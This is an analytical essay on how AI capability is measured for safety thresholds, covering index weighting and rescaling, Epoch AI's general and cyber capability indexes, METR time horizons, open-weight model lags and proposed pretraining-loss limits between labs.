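Artificial Analysis uses fixed limits to convert AA-Briefcase ratings. If scores are instead rescaled so that the worst model on each benchmark gets 0 and the best gets 1, a model's result depends on which other models are included. A hypothetical example compares two models, A and B, on three equally weighted benchmarks.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Index without C | Index with C |
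|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 72% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Model C | 22% | 32% | 40% | | 0 |

With only A and B, the better model on each benchmark scores 1 and the other scores 0. A wins two of the three benchmarks, so it leads on average by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding model C, which does worse than both on every benchmark, widens the ranges. On benchmark 1 the range becomes 22% to 62%, so B scores (60 − 22)/40 = 0.95, almost as much as A. The same happens on benchmark 2. On benchmark 3 the range becomes 40% to 60%, and A scores only 0.5. B now leads on average by 0.97 to 0.83.

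Rescaling divides each benchmark's scores by their range, so a percentage point counts for more when the range is narrower. Without C, the ranges are 2, 2 and 10 percentage points, and a point on benchmark 1 counts five times as much as a point on benchmark 3. With C, the ranges are 40, 40 and 20, and it counts half as much. A rule covering any model that scores above A would therefore apply to B only if C is in the pool, even though C poses no threat. The effect is usually smaller in a pool of dozens of models, but a new highest or lowest score still changes the weights. Fixed limits avoid this, though revising them would change the weights again.

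### Weights inferred from the data

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index for comparisons over time. The company's *AI Trends* describes this index as an IRT estimate of general capability across Artificial Analysis' evaluations. Like the ECI, it has no list of weights, and each result's weight depends on how precisely that result locates a model on the scale.

When a model's capability rises by one point, its expected score $\mu$ on a benchmark rises by about $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$. Dividing the noise in the result by this rate gives the uncertainty about capability, and the fit weights each result by roughly one over the square of that uncertainty. With the noise formula in Epoch AI's Bayesian model, the weight is

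$$w_b \approx \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. A steep slope therefore increases a benchmark's weight, while noise and saturation reduce it. Suppose a model has taken only ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, and that both are equally noisy.

| Model's capability | Weight of ARC-AGI | Weight of WeirdML |
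|---|---|---|
| 145 | 87% | 13% |
| 160 | 62% | 38% |
| 170 | 27% | 73% |

The weights differ from model to model. ARC-AGI carries most of the weight for a model near its difficulty and less as the model approaches a perfect score. This is an advantage over weights set by hand, because a saturated benchmark loses influence without anyone publishing a new version of the index.

The fit gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with the others, which is a drawback for safety. If a test measures an unusual skill, its results will scatter widely around what the general score predicts. The fit treats this scatter as noise, and doubling the noise cuts the test's weight to a quarter. A test of a rare but dangerous ability could therefore have little effect on the index because it measures something the other benchmarks miss, which is also the reason to run it. Artificial Analysis can give such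 a test any weight it chooses, but it then has to justify that weight.

Inferred weights also depend on how the data are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted average scores for whole benchmarks, such as one number per model for MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same.

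Suppose one benchmark places a model at 150 and another at 160, with equal precision. The combined estimate is 155. If the second benchmark's makers publish it as two halves and each counts as a full benchmark, the estimate rises to (150 + 160 + 160)/3 = 156.7, enough to put the model over a threshold of 156. The standard error also falls by 18%, because the fit treats the halves as independent evidence. Epoch AI's newer fit estimates each benchmark's noise separately and may give two noisy halves somewhat less weight, but it would still double-count any peculiarity they share. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting individual questions where the data exist.

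Choosing which benchmarks to include is also a way of weighting them, since an excluded benchmark has a weight of zero. The ECI's method requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings. Epoch therefore avoids choosing limits like those Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Briefcase, but loses whatever the excluded benchmarks measure.

### Faulty questions and score ceilings

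Some benchmarks contain impossible tasks or questions with wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model cannot score 100%. If an index doesn't account for this, a score near the achievable maximum will look like remaining weakness. Index makers can correct the scores by dividing them by that maximum, but they first have to estimate it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses maximum scores below 100% for two benchmarks. In CyberGym, models try to crash programs using 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it treated 95% as the maximum. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, and its makers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI used 65% as the maximum, so a model that succeeds on 292 of the 898 scores 50% instead of 33%.

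Even a small correction to a benchmark's ceiling matters for strong models because the logistic curve is flat near the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% turns a score of 90% into 94.7%. If the benchmark's difficulty and slope stay the same, this raises the capability implied by the score by 7 ECI points. A score of 50% becomes 52.6%, which raises the implied capability by only 1 point. Rescaling the raw scores linearly therefore changes capability estimates unevenly and can alter the distance between models. A model's results on other benchmarks would dilute the effect, and Epoch AI found that its conclusions were not sensitive to the ExploitGym ceiling as long as it was at least 50%.

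Grading errors have similar effects. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct programs had been counted as failures. In November, it regraded every model on CritPt after its developers improved the grading. Such corrections change a model's score even though the model is the same. More corrections are likely. In October, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to decide on four.

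### More than one dimension

The choice of weights matters partly because benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Claude models do better on coding and worse on images than their single score predicts, and Ho and colleagues found the reverse for Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified than its score predicted, and Gemini models did better on GeoBench. They see this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google more for images.

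The same pattern appears when researchers derive the dimensions from the data. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of benchmarks that explain most of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, report that two components account for most of the variation. The first resembles the general score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. An index with more coding benchmarks will therefore favor Claude models, and one with more image benchmarks will favor Gemini.

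Outside researchers extended the ECI to four dimensions in late summer 2026 and included people as test-takers. The dimensions roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models beat every human group on scientific knowledge but trailed every group except average people on abstract puzzles. A single score can't represent both rankings, and the four-dimensional version predicted hidden scores much better than a one-dimensional one.

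However, the data could barely support four dimensions. Only 6% of the possible results were available, and the fit did not converge on a single solution until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 mostly older or smaller models differently. A threshold on one of these dimensions would avoid hiding a specialized skill in an average, but it would depend on more assumptions than a threshold on the general score.

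### How Epoch AI measures cyber capability

A simpler approach is to choose a domain in advance and score it separately. Artificial Analysis does this for professions such as law, medicine and finance, and weights each index differently (Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*). Epoch AI's Cyber ECI does so for cybersecurity, which is closer to what safety policies cover.

The general ECI includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits all the benchmarks together using the older least-squares method. It then uses this fit to calculate cyber scores on the general scale, as it does for mathematics and software engineering.

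The method prevents comparisons of long-run growth between domains. If all models improved twice as fast at hacking as at other tasks, the fit would give the cyber benchmarks steeper slopes, and the Cyber ECI would still rise at about the general pace. A threshold based on the Cyber ECI's trend would therefore mostly track general progress. The index would still show if a single model jumped ahead in hacking compared with others that have similar general scores.

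Epoch AI published the first version of its cyber index in June 2026, with about fifteen sets of cyber tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI companies and academic groups. Most of them measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness, and only one is explicitly about defense. Epoch AI splits AISI's hacking challenges into four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. It also considered entering each of the 41 vulnerabilities in another test, ExploitBench, as a separate benchmark, but decided against it, which kept ExploitBench from gaining a great deal of extra weight.

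Gaps in public reporting also limit which results Epoch's cyber index can include. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI could not use this result because AISI had not published the model's average progress, which the index requires. The omission probably made Mythos Preview's score somewhat too low.

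### What the cyber index showed for Mythos Preview

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Five months is well within the cyber interval, so these figures do not show that the model was further ahead in cyber than in general capability.

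Before this analysis, some commentators had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Part of the confusion arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. Newer and harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed it. Anyone applying a cyber threshold based only on the older tests could have rated the two models as equal.

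The index covers a model's ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities much less completely, because no unsaturated benchmark tested this in source code. Epoch AI looked at real-world reports instead. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so some of the increase may reflect a bigger search effort. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. A single cyber score does not separate these two abilities, just as a general score does not separate cyber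 from mathematics.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so policymakers want to know how long such models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Estimates of this lag differ between general and cyber indexes.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. On the general ECI, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

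The lag is longer in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest Cyber ECI of any open-weight model in October. Closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses AISI's own tests, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

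| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ECI, from January 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Cyber ECI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI cyber tests, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The difference must come from differences in the tests, the models or the dates, not from anchoring. A lag depends only on which closed model first matched the open one, so any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order, even a nonlinear one, leaves the lag unchanged.

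Timing explains some of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, after Barry's estimate, and nobody has yet placed it on the Cyber ECI in these comparisons. Its lag was 64 days at release and grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out, so lags measured on release days will be smaller than lags measured between releases. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release, so a lag of about six months is possible even on a general index.

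The tests probably matter as well. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is. Several of the cyber benchmarks are private, so developers cannot train on them as directly. Luck may bias the comparison in the other direction. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to cross a given score has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models, so a closed model is more likely to get an early crossing date by luck, which would exaggerate the lag.

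The most direct comparison is within Epoch AI's own work, which supports a longer lag in cyber (six to seven months) than in general capabilities (four months). AISI's range of four to seven months is compatible with a much smaller difference. A policymaker who applied the three-month figure to hacking would probably expect open-weight models to reach a dangerous level sooner than they will, and might restrict a model that a cyber threshold would have allowed.

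### When general and domain scores disagree

One advantage of general scores over domain scores is that they can serve as an early warning, especially for a new model with few domain results. Most skills rise together, so a model with a very high general score is likely to be good at hacking even if nobody has tested that skill. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' single number explained 71% of the variation on average.

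A general score is also less noisy because it draws on more tests. Suppose each benchmark measures a model's capability with an independent error of 8 points. Combining sixteen results reduces the error to 2 points, while combining two, the minimum for a domain-specific ECI, reduces it only to 5.7. Chance therefore causes more misclassifications with a domain threshold, and a model whose developer runs only a few cyber tests could fall on either side of it. The general score's advantage shrinks if the results share errors, as the two halves of a split benchmark would.

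More data cannot correct the general score's error about a specialized model, because the score measures overall capability rather than capability in one domain. If the limit were 160 on both the general and cyber scores, a model specialized in hacking might score 152 in general and 164 in cyber, exceeding only the cyber limit. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their domain. An open-weight model with the opposite profile, 162 in general and 154 in cyber, would exceed only the general limit.

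The two limits do not have to be equal, since the same number on the Cyber ECI and the general ECI reflects a typical relationship and does not measure how dangerous either level is. A lower general limit would catch more specialized models but also more models with weak cyber skills. A model may also have no general score to compare with a limit. Epoch AI had enough cyber results to place the early version of Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI but has no general ECI score for that version.

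## METR time horizons: a scale fixed by human working time

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. This unit is familiar, whereas readers can't tell from a limit of 160 on an index what a model at that level can do. The time horizon needs no anchor model, because human working times fix its zero and its unit. But the result depends on which people METR timed, which tasks it gave them, and how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI.

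### From success rates to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and times them on self-contained tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program checks the results.

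For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - s\,\log_2 t$$

Here $a$ reflects the model's ability, and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{a/s}$. For a model with a two-hour horizon and $s = 0.6$, the curve gives a 65% chance on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks.

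Time horizons have a true zero, so a threshold can safely use a percentage margin, unlike on an index. A rule for models with a horizon "more than 20% longer than o1's" gives the same result in minutes and in hours. Adding a new AI model also leaves the other models' horizons unchanged, because METR fits each model's curve separately.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's testers also came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always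 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which require more reliable performance. METR (2026) warns that one curve with two parameters cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Suppose the model with the two-hour horizon improves only on the longest tasks. The fitted curve becomes flatter, with $s = 0.4$ and a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours. Its predicted success on eight-hour tasks rises from 23% to 34%, but its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 14. A safety rule that applies to models with 80% horizons above 20 minutes would therefore stop covering this model after it improved.

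### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that had to rise with human time and have the same shape for every AI model. They also built an item response theory (IRT) version, in which tasks with equal human times can differ in difficulty and related tasks can be harder or easier as a group.

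Difficulty for AI rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the new curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both new curves did better than a straight-line fit on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly affects a limit of several hours.

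A limit on horizon growth could be affected if a similar flat stretch exists further up the scale. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit of difficulty every four months, and each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty but only a quarter of a unit in a flat stretch. The horizon would then normally double every four months, but every month in the flat stretch. There, it would grow from 2 to 30 minutes in about four months instead of almost sixteen, even though ability was improving at the same pace. METR's straight-line fit smooths out most of this effect in the current data. The tasks in the suite take up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows the shape of the curve for longer tasks, and that it could become unusually flat or steep.

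The IRT version gives each AI model an ability score with no connection to hours. Nguyen and Fithian converted these scores to a time scale by choosing only a zero and a unit, and the converted scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). They matched visibly better than the horizons from the same IRT fit did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a capability index labeled in hours than as a literal measure of task length. This supports using the chart to follow progress, but calls for caution about any particular number of hours.

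In some domains, the time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time correlated only weakly with AI success. A limit set in hours for such tasks would have a clear unit but little connection to capability.

### Whose working time?

METR fits its curve as if each task's human time were known exactly, but about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate.

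ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how uncertainty in human times affects the horizons. Random errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual people differ from one another.

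Another problem is that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The two successes have a geometric mean of 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least 4 hours, or 41% longer. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised AI models' horizons by 28–47%.

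The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every human time should be twice as long, every horizon doubles too, and the proportional growth from one model to the next stays the same. A change of unit cancels out of a slope ratio in the same way.

A threshold stated in hours is therefore sensitive to measurement error. If METR measures a model at 12 hours, a 2.3-fold error could put the true figure between about 5 and 28 hours, so the model could be on either side of an 8-hour or 24-hour limit. A threshold stated as a growth rate is more robust. If the measured doubling time is 3.6 months, changing it by 10% either way gives 3.2 to 4.0 months. A rule triggered by doubling in less than six months would apply throughout that range, but a rule set at 3.5 months might not.

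The growth rate could also be biased if METR assigned its strongest testers to the hardest tasks, because this would understate human times more on long tasks than on short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. As a rough illustration, suppose the human times are correct at one minute but half the true value at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. That range covers 9.9 doublings as measured and 10.9 in reality, so the true doubling time would be 3.3 months instead of 3.6. Even this fairly large bias would change the growth rate by only about 10%.

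Past growth is also much easier to establish than future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data. The four trends fit about equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts differed widely. A rule that applies once growth has reached a certain rate is therefore better supported than one that relies on a predicted date for reaching some number of hours.

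### Too few long tasks

The horizon of a very strong model is also uncertain because the suite has too few tasks that it fails. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR also had to estimate the human time more often for long tasks than for shorter ones.

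With so little data at the top, the statistical method affects the result more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme parameter values. According to METR (2026), the correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. A model previously measured at 10 hours could drop to 8, below a limit of 9, without any new test. Because recent models' horizons shrank more, the measured growth rate also fell slightly. There is no record of the correction changing a safety decision.

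METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate shows that the model exceeded a limit of 8 hours, but not whether it exceeded a limit of 24 hours, which is well inside the interval.

Adding long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a suite that reaches twice as far stays useful for only 3.6 months longer.

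*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update that METR published in November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks extend the scale's range but also change what an hour on it means. A model's horizon is defined for a particular collection of tasks, so a 24-hour limit written for the old suite may be easier or harder to reach on the new one. METR can estimate the difference by running the same AI models on both suites. Index makers face the same linking problem when they change benchmarks.

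The update also includes tasks that require judgment, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. These ratings do not convert naturally into hours, since a person can spend a week on an evaluation and still produce a bad one.

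METR now also has its own capability index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues present alongside the time horizons. An index can cover tasks that have no reliable human completion time, but a limit set on the index has to be converted whenever the scale changes, as with the ECI.

### From index points to hours

Converting an index score into hours seems to offer the wide coverage of an index together with an understandable unit. Ho and colleagues did this by comparing their capability scores with METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the shared models and used the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, is

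$$\text{horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85, so capability accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizons. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 3.8 minutes, close to its measured horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5's 2.65, on its high setting, converts to 3.0 hours, about a third more than METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes.

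The same formula gives the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. The horizon doubles when capability rises by $\ln 2/3.69 = 0.188$ units. The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 20 ECI points, so 0.188 units is about 4.5 points. Epoch AI gave a rounder figure of 5 points when the ECI launched.

An error in the index therefore becomes a multiplication error in hours. Placing the anchor model GPT-5 one point too high lowers a score of 174 by about 2.2 points. In hours, the factor is

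$$2^{2.2/5} = 1.36 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^{2.2/4.5} = 1.40$$

An error of a factor of 1.4 would make a model that should convert to 28 hours appear at 20, below a limit of 24. This 40% error in hours is equivalent to an error of 2.2 points, which looks smaller next to a score of 174. It corresponds to less than two months of progress. The following table compares this error with the others, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

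| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Testers consistently faster or slower than typical professionals | 2.3-fold either way | 4.3 months either way |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 22–32% too short | 1.3–2.0 months |
| METR's regularization mistake | Up to 25% too long | 1.2 months |
| Interval for Mythos Preview | 8.5–55 hours around 16 | 3.3 months down, 6.4 up |
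| GPT-5 placed one ECI point too high | 1.4-fold too short | 1.6–1.7 months |

The anchor error is smaller than the uncertainty about human times or about Mythos Preview. The conversion's imperfect fit adds another error. If the models' horizons have a standard deviation of two doublings, an $R^2$ of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7.

The choice of slope also matters in extrapolation. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's. Extrapolating from GPT-5's measured horizon gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of 64 hours at 5 points per doubling and 92 hours at 4.5. Rounding the slope has about as much effect as the anchor error. Both results are far above 27 hours, the longest horizon in METR's November update. The task suites differ, so this comparison does not prove the conversion wrong, but a formula fitted to models with horizons of minutes or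 a few hours is weak evidence about horizons of several days.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap when he compared converted horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is too large for any plausible anchor error to explain. A better explanation is that the two kinds of work differ. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is a strong objection to treating a converted horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary workplace, but a weaker objection to comparing models on METR's scale,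 provided that they attempt the same tasks and the rule uses the same success rate for all of them.

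## Comparing laboratories: pretraining loss and capability indices as shared limits

METR can compare models from different companies because it gives all of them the same tasks. An agreement between laboratories also needs a measure that works the same way for each of them, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated which one to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that a limit on loss alone would stop some weaker models while allowing stronger ones, and that laboratories should also track capability indexes. Both measures have problems as shared limits, because the two companies' published loss figures are not comparable, and Anthropic's index and the public ECI differ by more than seven points for a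 recent model.

### Pachocki's proposal

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to solve problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss depends only on the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all $N$ tokens in a test text, and perplexity is another way to express it:

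$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model gave "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 20%, 50% and 10%, its loss would be (1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.53 and its perplexity 4.6. The model would predict as well as someone guessing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit on loss sets a minimum that models must stay above.

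Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

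Pretraining loss has advantages as a shared limit. It summarizes broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, whereas an index score is available only once a model is largely finished. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased but already in use inside the company, so a limit that applied only at release would not have covered it.

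*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Pretraining loss is hard to compare across laboratories, it is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

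Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero. The lowest possible loss is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how large an improvement is. If it is 0.65 on OpenAI's test data, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable loss (0.06 out of 0.11). If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only 13% (0.06 out of 0.46).

OpenAI could reach the 0.70 mark soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. It would take about two and a half months to get to 0.70 at the faster rate and almost a year and a half at the slower one.

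The ECI's growth did not speed up by anywhere near a factor of seven over the same period. A threshold set at a doubling of the trend's slope could therefore trigger on loss but not on the index. Equal changes in loss need not correspond to equal changes in index points, so a slope ratio from one measure cannot replace a slope ratio from the other.

### Why one laboratory's loss is not another's

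OpenAI measured its models' loss on private code from its own codebase, with figures from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. A rule that stopped every model with an unadjusted loss below 0.70 would stop Claude 1 and allow GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable.

Nobody has proposed doing that, but the reasons for the mismatch matter to anyone drafting a real limit. One reason is tokenization, which is how a model's software cuts text into tokens. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A larger vocabulary usually means longer and fewer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the text equally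 well.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical models that assign the same total probability to a 1,000-character passage.

| | Model with long tokens | Model with short tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss over the passage | 200 | 200 |
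| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the model with short tokens, although both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Several OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's concern by saying that adjusting for it is not hard. They are right about tokenization, because on a given text the adjustment only changes the unit.

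However, tokenization cannot explain the whole gap between the two companies. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about equally good at prediction, Anthropic's software would have to cut the same text into more than three times as many tokens to turn 0.761 into 0.237. The test data must differ as well, and no conversion formula corrects for that. Code is more repetitive than prose, and models may rank differently on code and on news articles. Changing the test data can therefore change which model scores better, just as replacing the benchmarks in an index can.

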